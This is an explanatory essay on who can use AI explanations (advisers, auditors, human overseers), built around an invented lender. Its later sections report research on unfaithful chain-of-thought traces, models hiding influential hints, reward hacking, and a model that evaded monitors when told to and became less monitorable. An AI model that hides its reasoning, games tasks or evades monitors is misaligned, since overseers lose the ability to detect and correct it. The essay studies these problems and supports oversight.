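The lender could choose comparable cases as selectively as it chooses reasons. A fixed rule would prevent this, for example by requiring the lender to show the most similar approved applicant for each input that lowered the score. The lender would also have to remove details that could identify people, which is difficult when the comparable applicant comes from a small village.

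Other proxies would need different information. A lawyer would want a record of which data the system used and when. A bank employee could pass on the reasons, the useful evidence and how to appeal, but she could do little with error rates unless she had someone at the bank to report a pattern to.

### Gatekeepers with interests of their own

Writing for proxies gives them power over the people who depend on them. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* raises this objection to governments publishing technical information about their algorithms. Most people can't use such information until somebody selects, interprets and simplifies it. Government officials often can't do this themselves, so they hire AI experts, often from the companies that built the tools. These experts can mislead both officials and the public, and existing forms of accountability don't cover them. Pamuk accepts that transparency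 may still help people contest decisions, especially compared with total secrecy.

Pamuk wants governments to justify a whole system to the public in terms people can understand, including why they set it up, what it is meant to optimise, how well it does so, and who gains or loses from it. This would help people debate whether a lender should deduct points for rural addresses at all, but it would not help the applicant whose address is out of date, because no public account of the system would reveal a mistake in his file.

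Her objection is strongest against experts who work for the supplier. It is weaker against a tenants' union, which doesn't sell the software it explains, though members who can't read the documentation still can't check the union's account of it. The lender could reduce this dependence by sending the same material to several organisations and letting the applicant see everything his adviser sees, so that he can get a second opinion. Advocates can also limit their own role, as the lawyer who worked with the Irula families did by going to court only after the community had tried other means.

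Advocates' goals may also differ from their clients'. A lawyer who needs plaintiffs for a test case might neglect their individual outcomes, although the Boston lawyer in the tenant-screening case said that finding plaintiffs also meant helping people with their own rental refusals. Money can create a sharper conflict. ASHAs, for example, are paid for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up.

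Sehgal and colleagues had an actor phone 20 ASHAs while posing as a woman worried about family planning. The ASHAs often returned to health risks, denied the concern or promised unspecified help. Less often, they took up the concern or left the decision to the caller. They later tried a chatbot designed for practising such conversations, and several suggested playing its audio to clients' relatives. The study wasn't designed to test whether the payments caused any of this, but its findings do suggest that some proxies would use an AI explanation mainly to persuade.

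Proxies could be required to disclose how they are paid, though a woman who depends on her local health worker may have nobody else to ask. Sehgal and colleagues suggest a more useful safeguard, judging the conversation by whether the woman understood her options and made her own choice. By their standard, an informed refusal is a legitimate outcome. An employer that counts only how many people agree would reward the wrong behaviour.

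### Too few proxies with too little time

Legal help is scarce. A housing official near Boston told Karusala and colleagues that most legal services for housing focused on people who might lose their homes, and fewer helped people whose applications had been rejected. Proxies are also busy, and there is no reason to expect a lawyer with a hundred files to read explanations more carefully than a loan officer does.

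A proxy can use what she learns about a lender more than once. Suppose the lender's full documentation takes ten hours to study, and a wrong refusal harms an applicant as much as losing five hours would. He would never study the documentation for his own case. For an adviser who sees 100 of this lender's refused applicants a year, the reading takes six minutes per client. If ten of the refusals are wrong and she overturns them all with two-hour appeals, her clients recover the equivalent of 50 hours for 30 hours of her work, not counting the time she spends looking through each file. An adviser with only ten such clients, one of them wrongly refused, would work 12 hours to recover five.

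Full documentation is therefore worth writing for organisations that see many decisions by the same system. A relative who helps with a single refusal needs little more than a clear letter. A lender could also save an adviser time by using the same format for every client and marking what has changed since her last case.

An explanation written for a proxy doesn't directly help someone who has no proxy. The Boston housing authorities listed legal services in their refusal letters, but applicants didn't always use them. Karusala and colleagues suggest that a system could ask applicants whether they would like an advocate to contact them, so they wouldn't have to find one. People who never meet an advocate can still benefit if one gets a rule changed. If the adviser persuades the lender to drop the deduction, every rural applicant gains 8 points. But an applicant with an outdated address and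 no adviser would still have to spot the error himself.

He can do that only if the lender writes to him as well. Organisations may treat an explanation to a proxy as a substitute for one to the person affected, and tell people to ask their lawyer or doctor. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, calls for giving patients a plain account, in their own language, of what the system found and why. Some patients there already use AI tools on their phones, with no clinician present to explain the result.

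A direct answer also matters to people who can't change the outcome, but a proxy can matter to them too. A woman near Boston knew she had no legal defence when the housing authority was ending her voucher. She still wished she had had an advocate at the hearing, so that she could at least have left with her dignity.

The letter to the applicant can be short, giving the reasons, the evidence that would change the result and how to appeal. It should also offer to send the longer version to any adviser he names. The lender shouldn't choose the adviser, because the applicant may not want his brother, or even a local charity, to know about his debts.

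## What do auditors and human overseers need that end users do not?

A letter that explains a decision well to an applicant is little use to an auditor or an overseer. An auditor wants to know how often the system treats people wrongly, and the reasons for any one refusal matter to her mainly as a clue to that. She can ask the lender about everyone who applied, whereas a debt adviser knows only the applicants who come to her, most of whom the lender refused. An overseer has to decide, often within minutes, whether to let an output take effect.

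### Testing decisions directly

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much a rural address harms applicants at the invented lender. She has the files of all 300 rural applicants from last year, of whom the lender approved 120 and refused 180. Explanations that attribute the score to each factor, measured against an urban baseline, give −8 for address in all 300 cases, including the 120 approvals, so they don't show her in which cases the address decided the outcome. Refusal letters that mention only income don't show this either.

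She could instead run every file through the system again, changing the address to an urban one and leaving everything else alone.

| | Actual address | Address switched to urban |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 120 | 210 |
| Refused | 180 | 90 |

Changing the address from rural to urban turns 90 refusals into approvals, so the lender refused 30% of its rural applicants only because of their address. No explanation of a single decision contains that figure. One man can learn from a counterfactual that he would have got the loan with an urban address, but not whether the same is true of 89 other people or of nobody else.

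The auditor could get the same number by collecting counterfactuals for all 180 refusals and counting those that name the address. But this works only if the lender always names the address when it was decisive, and she would have to query the system to check that. This is why Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to test decisions instead. Even checking that an explanation has anything to do with the decision requires queries, and an examiner who can query the system can run her own tests on data she chooses. The researchers don't claim that queries can settle every legal question about a system, and they say more research is needed on which questions they can settle.

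*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) analyses an auditor or a group of users who pool decisions and explanations to look for inconsistencies, as the debt adviser did with her two clients' letters. When a system has many inputs, this check can take an impractically large number of queries. The difficulty depends largely on how local the explanations are, meaning how narrow a range of similar cases each one covers. If hardly any two applicants fall within the same range, hardly any of their letters can contradict each other, and a lender could make up all of them without the check revealing it.

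The switching test can also miss a penalty on rural applicants. Suppose the lender replaces the address in its formula with a deduction for distance from the nearest bank branch. Switching the address would then change nothing, though rural applicants would still lose out. To notice this, the auditor has to compare approval rates. Say the lender originally approved 75% of urban applicants and 40% of rural ones. With urban addresses, 70% of the rural applicants would have got loans, so the address accounts for 30 percentage points of the 35-point gap, and differences in income and debt account for the other five. If the gap stays at 35 points after the change but switching addresses no longer narrows it, she should look for another input that stands in for the address.

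These figures do not prove that the lender acted wrongly. The lender may argue that rural borrowers repay less often, and the auditor would need repayment records to check. Even if the records supported this, the argument might fail in law, since the Finnish tribunal told Svea that it could not rely solely on how other people behave.

### Access and records

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least *black-box access*, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. An auditor with this access can try cases that haven't come up yet, without having to understand the system's inner workings. She also gets evidence of how the system behaves, which documents alone can't give her.

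An auditor who queries a lender's model learns only about the copy she queries. To find out whether that copy made last year's decisions, she needs a log of each decision with the inputs, the output and the version of the model. She can then run the logged inputs again. If 12 of 300 outcomes don't match, staff may have overridden the score, or the lender may have used a different version at the time.

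| What the auditor gets | What she can find out at the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Query access | How many decisions change when the address changes |
| Logged inputs, outputs and model versions | Whether the copy she tested made the real decisions, and from what data |
| Documentation | Who chose the 8-point deduction, and on what evidence |
| Outcomes by group | Whether rural borrowers repay more or less often than urban borrowers with the same score |
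| The model's internals | Whether a rule affects a kind of applicant she hasn't tried |

The last row is the most contested, because companies guard their models closely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than queries. If the invented lender made the deduction only from rural applicants with incomes under 35, an auditor whose test cases all had higher incomes would conclude that the address had no effect, but anyone who could read the formula would see the rule immediately. A neural network has no such readable rule, so access to its internals helps only an auditor who has tools for interpreting them.

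Auditors depend on records that developers must keep before an audit begins. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the process of building and running it, to be independently assessed against set standards. This differs from explainability, because good logs and documentation make an audit possible even when nobody can explain the model. They still count opacity among the main obstacles to auditing. Another is that developers often work on several projects at once and tend to treat documentation as slow and optional. A company's own auditors can get access more easily than outsiders, but companies rarely share the results, and outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent.

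Public agencies face the same problem on a larger scale. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a US government inventory of 3,611 uses of AI in federal agencies, 445 of them classed as high-impact. He proposes that an agency keep a dossier on each AI system it uses in an official action, covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changes the rule the system applies would require a new legal procedure. If the lender were an agency, raising the rural deduction from 8 points to 10 would presumably require that procedure, but moving to a faster server would not.

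Caputo also wants judges to check whether an agency has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. He expects this to keep the cost of oversight down, because one evaluation can cover many decisions. The proposal is untested, and it would make weak audits more dangerous, because a court that relied on an audit would also accept its mistakes.

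### Explanations as leads

The case for giving auditors explanations is stronger when they don't know what to test. The invented lender has only three inputs, so an auditor can change each of them in turn. With 200 inputs, changing each one once for 300 applicants would take 60,000 queries, and changing every pair would take almost six million. An explanation that narrowed her search to ten suspicious inputs would reduce the 60,000 queries to 3,000.

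*XAudit* (2022) supports this idea. In its experiments, every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. In theory, the savings vary widely between explanation methods, and the worst-case results are much less encouraging. The paper leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to later research, although an auditor facing an uncooperative lender should expect both.

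An auditor can use an explanation as a lead without trusting it, because she will test it anyway. A false lead wastes some queries. A factor missing from the explanation is more dangerous, since she may never think to test it. She can reduce this risk by running the explanation method herself instead of accepting the lender's results.

Finding a bias is easier than measuring it. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020), explanations estimated the degree of bias less accurately than manual auditing did, and most detected only the most prominent bias. They also saved little work. For one method, preparing the example images of each concept took about as much effort as assembling the test images for an audit.

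*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports a better result for explanations drawn from a model's internals. Auditors had to judge whether training had given a model a bias involving toxic comments. Each explanation listed the one to five internal features that mattered most. Judgements improved as the list grew, although the useful information levelled off after three features. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human auditors, so the experiment shows that the explanations contained useful information, but not whether people would use it.

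### Overseers in Polish job centres

An auditor can spend weeks on 300 files, while an overseer may have a few minutes for each file. In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system in job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, it used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third group, about 30% of the total, had serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little. Clerks could accept or refuse each classification, so they were overseers as well as operators.

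Clerks almost never overrode the system. Asghari and colleagues cite an override rate of 0.58%, or about one case in 170. A later estimate is higher, but still below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Clerks had to justify a decision only when they disagreed with the system. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, adds that the rules made a person's category difficult to change.

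A system that was right more than 99% of the time would need few overrides, so a low override rate alone doesn't prove that oversight failed. But Polish staff do not seem to have thought their system was that accurate. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The override rate also excludes disagreement from some clerks who changed the answers they entered to get the classification they wanted.

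A better explanation of each score would not have given clerks more time, protected them from their supervisors or shown them the system's deeper faults. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, examined the formula and found that the data were unreliable. They also found that its designers had misapplied a psychological measurement model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. For example, internal documents show that the ministry used data from a pilot to tune the formula to put about 60% of people in the second group and 20% in each of the others. A clerk with a perfect account of one man's score would learn why he fell on one side of a boundary, but not that the ministry had placed the boundary to produce those proportions.

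People outside the job centres had more success. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, and had to go to court for some of them. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective, and also potentially discriminatory because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third group. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, and the government decided to scrap the system by the end of 2019. This outcome favours auditors over overseers, although the court ruled on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data the system could use.

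### Why governments still rely on overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. It defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so its evidence covers operators as well as people whose only job is to watch. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

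Green's main objection is that all three approaches depend on people noticing when an algorithm is wrong, which most research suggests they can't do reliably. He draws on real deployments as well as experiments. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from the risk scores they receive, but frequently to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so an overseer can add a bias that the system didn't have.

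Green also objects that oversight policies let an agency adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that a person will check its outputs, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are especially easy to avoid, since even a clerk who approves everything may count as human involvement. Green would make an agency justify the tool in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification.

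Green himself cites some contrary evidence, a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Supervisors there had full discretion, but so did many of the judges, so discretion alone can't explain the difference. The doctors in simulated intensive care also caught some errors, so it is more useful to ask what helps overseers do this.

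The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts much of Green's diagnosis but still expects well-designed oversight to help. It suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions. It also criticises the assumption that overseers have real authority. When an algorithm standardised British exam grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

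The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets a case it can't handle. This matters because an obvious way to save an overseer's time is to send her only the cases where the system's confidence is low. Suppose the invented lender employs a reviewer to confirm 240 automatic refusals in an eight-hour day. She has two minutes for each, just enough to read an explanation but not to open the file. If the lender sends her only the 40 refusals with the lowest confidence, she has 12 minutes for each. But an outdated address doesn't lower the system's confidence, so she might never see that applicant's file.

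Some information is useful to an overseer only if she gets it in advance. The EDPS's account of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 describes pilots who hesitated or struggled to override software that unexpectedly pushed the nose down. They had received too little training and information about the software. A pilot in that position can't stop to read an explanation. She needs a global explanation during training, covering what the system can do, when it tends to fail and how to switch it off, and then a clear warning when it starts to fail.

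The lender's risk manager, who can suspend automatic refusals, also needs warnings more than reasons for individual refusals. Suppose a faulty update marks several urban districts as rural and the number of refusals doubles overnight. The attribution for each refusal would look normal, with the usual −8 for address. A chart of daily refusals by district would show the problem the next morning, and she could suspend the refusals promptly if she is allowed to act without waiting for a committee.

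No design guarantees that an overseer will catch errors, so someone has to check whether she does. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could leave people worse off. The lender could mix 50 scores it knows to be wrong into a month's cases and count how many the reviewer catches. It should also count the correct scores she overturns, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50. If she catches only five, the lender can't honestly tell applicants that a person checks its refusals.

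### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

Audits, like human oversight, can fail to provide real scrutiny. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit when employers use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), citing research by Groves and colleagues, reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law were published in the first six months.

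Nobody knows how many employers should have had an audit, so nineteen isn't a compliance rate, though it looks very low for a city of that size. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. An employer whose managers read every application might argue that its software does neither. If that argument holds, the law would reward the kind of nominal human involvement that Green criticises.

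An employer can also pass an audit that measures the wrong thing. For tools that score candidates, the law's method compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose an employer scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The audit finds no difference. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, then 18% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview. *Local Law 144* (2023) shows that this measure can underestimate bias, in theoretical examples and in data from a real recruitment application. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which can fail in the same way.

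Auditors have found the legal minimum too narrow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have published audit reports under the law, adds checks on governance and risk to the required statistics, because numbers alone do not capture how a biased tool affects people. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identify problems with the data, the groups covered, the measures and the reliability of the results. They work for an audit company that sells software for complying with the law, so they know the audits well but also have a commercial interest in cities adopting better versions of the law.

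The same conflict could affect audits. When an employer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be less thorough, and the employer can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. None of these studies measures how often this happens, so it remains a plausible suspicion. A regulator could reduce the risk by assigning auditors, and by setting the tests after learning how the employer uses the scores.

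### After a good audit

The best argument for putting auditors first is that an audit can help people who would never complain. Suppose the auditor at the invented lender avoids all the problems above and reports that the lender refused 90 rural applicants only because of their address. The lender then drops the deduction. If next year's applicants are similar, another 90 people will get loans without having to complain. Complaints alone would probably help far fewer. If rural applicants challenged refusals as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients do, at about 12%, only 11 of the 90 would try.

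But a finding about discrimination doesn't by itself reopen anyone's case, and last year's 90 applicants still have no loans. Poland's system for profiling unemployed people ran for five years before the government abolished it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal.

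The auditor's method affects how easily someone else can reopen the lender's decisions. A comparison of approval rates shows that rural applicants are approved less often, but not which applicants were harmed by their address. The switching test identifies them in a list of 90 files. A regulator could then order the lender to write to those people and decide again, provided the lender had kept records linking each file to a name.

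Even this could miss the man with the outdated address. His file is on the list, but if the repayment records support the deduction and the regulator lets the lender keep it, the lender would have no reason to reopen any of the 90 cases.

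## Who should read a language model's account of its own output?

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and recommends approving or refusing it. An auditor could still switch the addresses and count how many recommendations change, but she could no longer look up an 8-point deduction. Instead, the model could easily write reasons for every recommendation, and the applicant, the loan officer and the risk manager could all read them. Whether they should read them depends on which text they get and what they want it for.

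### The trace, the summary and the explanation on request

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. That writing is called its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace works like scratch paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers. This training favours traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not they accurately describe how the model reached them.

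Some products show users a summary in place of the trace. The model, or sometimes a different one, condenses the trace into a few readable lines. The summary can omit the most important sentence, and it can't restore anything the trace left out. People who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can usually read the whole trace.

The third text is an *explanation on request*, a new reply that the model writes from the conversation so far when a user asks for reasons. Developers train replies to look helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues give this training as a reason to distrust the step-by-step reasoning that older models wrote when asked for it, and it is equally a reason to distrust an explanation on request.

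A branch manager might add a note to one applicant's file saying "Seems unreliable to me." The trace might begin with the manager's doubts and then go through the income and the debt. The summary might read "Compared income with existing debt". If asked why it recommended a refusal, the model might reply that the applicant's income is low for the amount he wants to borrow. Everything in the three texts could be accurate, but only the trace mentions the note.

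Even the trace might not mention the address. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which everything that matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the trace, from unfaithful reasoning, in which some of it influences the answer directly. The trace can look plausible even when the reasoning is unfaithful. One way to check for direct influence is to measure how much the prompt reveals about the answer once the trace is known, which is the conditional mutual information, I(prompt; answer | trace). If it is near zero, the trace contains everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. If people could predict the lender's recommendations better when given the address as well as the trace, the address must have had some influence that the trace left out.

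A trace can pass this test without being faithful. If it ends with "so refuse", anyone can predict the answer, even if the model would have recommended a refusal whatever the earlier lines said.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

Researchers can plant one influence on a model and check whether the trace mentions it, which is useful because they can't easily list everything that influences the model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 498 multiple-choice academic questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace showed the answer depending on the hint.

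Five of the hints were written statements. They changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them.

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this option as the answer | 69.9% |
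| The automated grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these figures.

The two hints acknowledged least often in the traces are also the two that the loan officer is most likely to supply. She might type "I think he's a risk, do you agree?" or paste in the model's previous recommendation, whereas people rarely tell a chatbot that they obtained the answers without permission.

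Models differed widely, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained little of the difference. The results also depended on how the traces were judged. A second method, which first searched the traces for telltale words, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion, compared with 53.9% for the professor's opinion from the stricter judge. Many traces probably mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as independently reasoned, so a reader would learn of the opinion but not that it had decided the answer.

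Young took the design from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which, by Young's account, reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. Because the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ so much, the percentages are more useful for comparing hints or models within a study than for predicting how often a trace will be faithful in practice.

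A model that changes its answer for a reason unrelated to the hint also has a one-in-three chance of choosing the hinted option, since three other options remain. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also uses only questions the model gets right without the hint, so mistakes the model would have made anyway don't count.

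### What users can do with a trace

Young also compared the traces with the final answers that a user would see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of answers did. The gap was largest for models such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93% of traces and 0% of answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 95.5% of traces and 72.5% of answers.

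Young suggests that the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons, so some may simply have left the hint out of their answers, along with nearly everything else in the trace. Nobody in this experiment asked the models afterwards why they chose their answers, so the figures don't measure how honest an explanation on request would have been. Either way, users who read only the answer would usually not have known about the hint.

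Showing them the trace would give them more information, but they would need time to read it. In Young's study the median trace ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a trace would take between 2.6 and 12 minutes to read. Even an explanation that exposed every wrong score would save the loan officer only two minutes per applicant, so she would lose time even on the shortest of these traces. A convincing trace for a wrong recommendation could also persuade her to accept it, as GPT-3's reasons persuaded the people who rated news headlines.

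If she suspects a particular influence, an easier option is to start a new conversation, leave out her own opinion or the manager's note, and ask again. This is Young's experiment on a small scale, and it works whether or not the trace is faithful. Answers can vary from one run to the next, so she should repeat the test a few times before attributing a change to what she left out. The test won't reveal an influence she hasn't thought of, and a refused applicant usually can't run the lender's model at all.

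A refused applicant has more reason than the officer to spend 12 minutes reading a trace, because he has only one to read and may spot a wrong address in it. But if the trace doesn't mention his address, he can't conclude that the address didn't affect the decision.

Users of AI agents, which carry out long tasks, may need to see actions more than reasons. Users who can see what an agent is about to do and stop it are acting as overseers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users greater visibility and control before restoring access to some staff.

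### The case for giving traces to overseers

Overseers can use traces that would be too unreliable for a single user. Suppose the manager's notes wrongly change ten recommendations, and each trace has a 70% chance of mentioning the note. An applicant who reads only his own trace has a 30% chance of finding no mention of it. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all ten traces leave out the note is about six in a million (0.3^10), so a risk manager who reads all ten will almost certainly notice the problem.

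The omissions may not be independent, because a model can regularly leave out a particular kind of influence. One of Young's models, Step-3.5-Flash, acknowledged the hint about an earlier answer only 13.9% of the time. At that rate, ten traces would all omit it about 22% of the time.

Korbak and 40 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, make the general case for using traces to oversee models. They propose that an automated monitor read each trace and flag anything suspicious. The developer could then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. In past tests, when models exploited a flaw in a task or manipulated data, their traces often showed it, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

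They give two reasons why a trace might contain such evidence. The first is necessity, because the usual design of language models limits how many reasoning steps they can take before the next word, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the written text. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary sense. The second is propensity, because models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this the weaker reason, since a change in training could remove the tendency.

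The argument from necessity covers only tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. Refusing a man because of his address takes almost no reasoning, so a model could do it without writing anything about the address. Planning a sophisticated cyberattack probably takes long reasoning. Traces are therefore better suited to catching elaborate misconduct than an unstated bias against rural applicants, which an auditor can find by switching the addresses on applications. Korbak and colleagues recommend using traces alongside other safeguards, and warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when a task doesn't require written reasoning.

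Overseers don't need a trace to be a complete account, so researchers increasingly measure *monitorability* instead of faithfulness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-run measures in which another language model scores a trace for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The paper also raises the possibility that AI monitors could understand traces that people can't. Such traces might still serve an AI overseer but would be useless to an applicant or a loan officer.

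### Pressure to make traces look good

The audiences' interests conflict if developers start to care how a trace looks. Suppose the lender shows applicants the full trace, and one of them reads that his spelling mistakes suggest he is careless with money. He complains, and newspapers report it. The developer could train the model to give spelling no weight or, probably more easily, train it not to write such sentences. Either change would stop the complaints, but after the second, spelling might still lower applicants' chances, and the risk manager would no longer see the sentences that revealed it.

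Korbak and colleagues see this danger in making traces public. They accept that users could spot and report problems, but expect publication to put pressure on developers to make the traces "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational risks. They do not recommend for or against it.

Showing users a summary lets a developer polish what they read and leave the trace alone, which seems to avoid the conflict, but it also lets the developer remove whatever might embarrass it. Users have nothing to compare the summary with. An auditor with access to both could take a sample and count how often a summary omits something that the trace relied on.

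Keeping traces private doesn't fully protect them either. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training the answers to please people can also change the traces. If the people who rate a model's answers can see the traces, their ratings may reflect what they read there. Developers may also have good reasons to train traces directly, for instance to make them shorter or their reasoning sounder. Korbak and colleagues think some training of this kind might make models safer, and they don't want developers to put preserving today's traces above everything else.

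### OpenAI's statements about its traces

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its traces. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease "substantial". When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that the findings came largely from tests of this kind and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety and security rules.

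OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and presented this as evidence that Astra behaves better. That figure is harder to interpret when monitorability has fallen. If monitors flagged 80 of the 100 runs in which the old model misbehaved, and 40 runs of the new model, the new model might have misbehaved in 50 runs, with monitors catching the same 80%, or in 100 runs, with monitors catching only 40%. The second explanation isn't necessarily right, since OpenAI's monitors can see actions as well as traces and the company ran other tests of behaviour, but the count of flags alone can't rule it out.

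OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders, which score a model's work during this stage, should not see its step-by-step reasoning. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't directly reward it for reading well. The guidelines also recommend storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, which would help an investigator reconstruct an incident.

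Developers can break the guideline by mistake. OpenAI accidentally exposed traces to graders while training several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability as a result, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Changes to a model's design could make traces less informative even if no grader reads them. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that runs information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation before each written word. Several safety experts were alarmed. Astra's own traces concerned them less than the possibility that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,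 to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

In November, Pachocki proposed common limits on the development of more capable models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects current methods of auditing models to degrade further and suggests that developers hold back until they reach a milestone such as a successor to trace monitoring. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the first limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026). OpenAI pointed out that it had lost ground to rivals by pausing its own training, so it has a commercial interest in limits that bind everyone.

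Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, though outside auditors are beginning to check some of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine models, training records and monitoring systems, and assess whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to work against its developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

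### How AI overseers read other models' accounts

A large company can't employ enough people to read all the traces, so another model usually reads them first. The lender could do the same, with one model recommending refusals and a second checking them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Accuracy* how one model responds to an account of another's work. They gave five AI overseers 19 tasks based on restaurant reviews. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant to a customer with several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and the overseer had to accept or reject the recommendation. The recommendation either met every criterion or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the evidence always included the review that exposed the problem.

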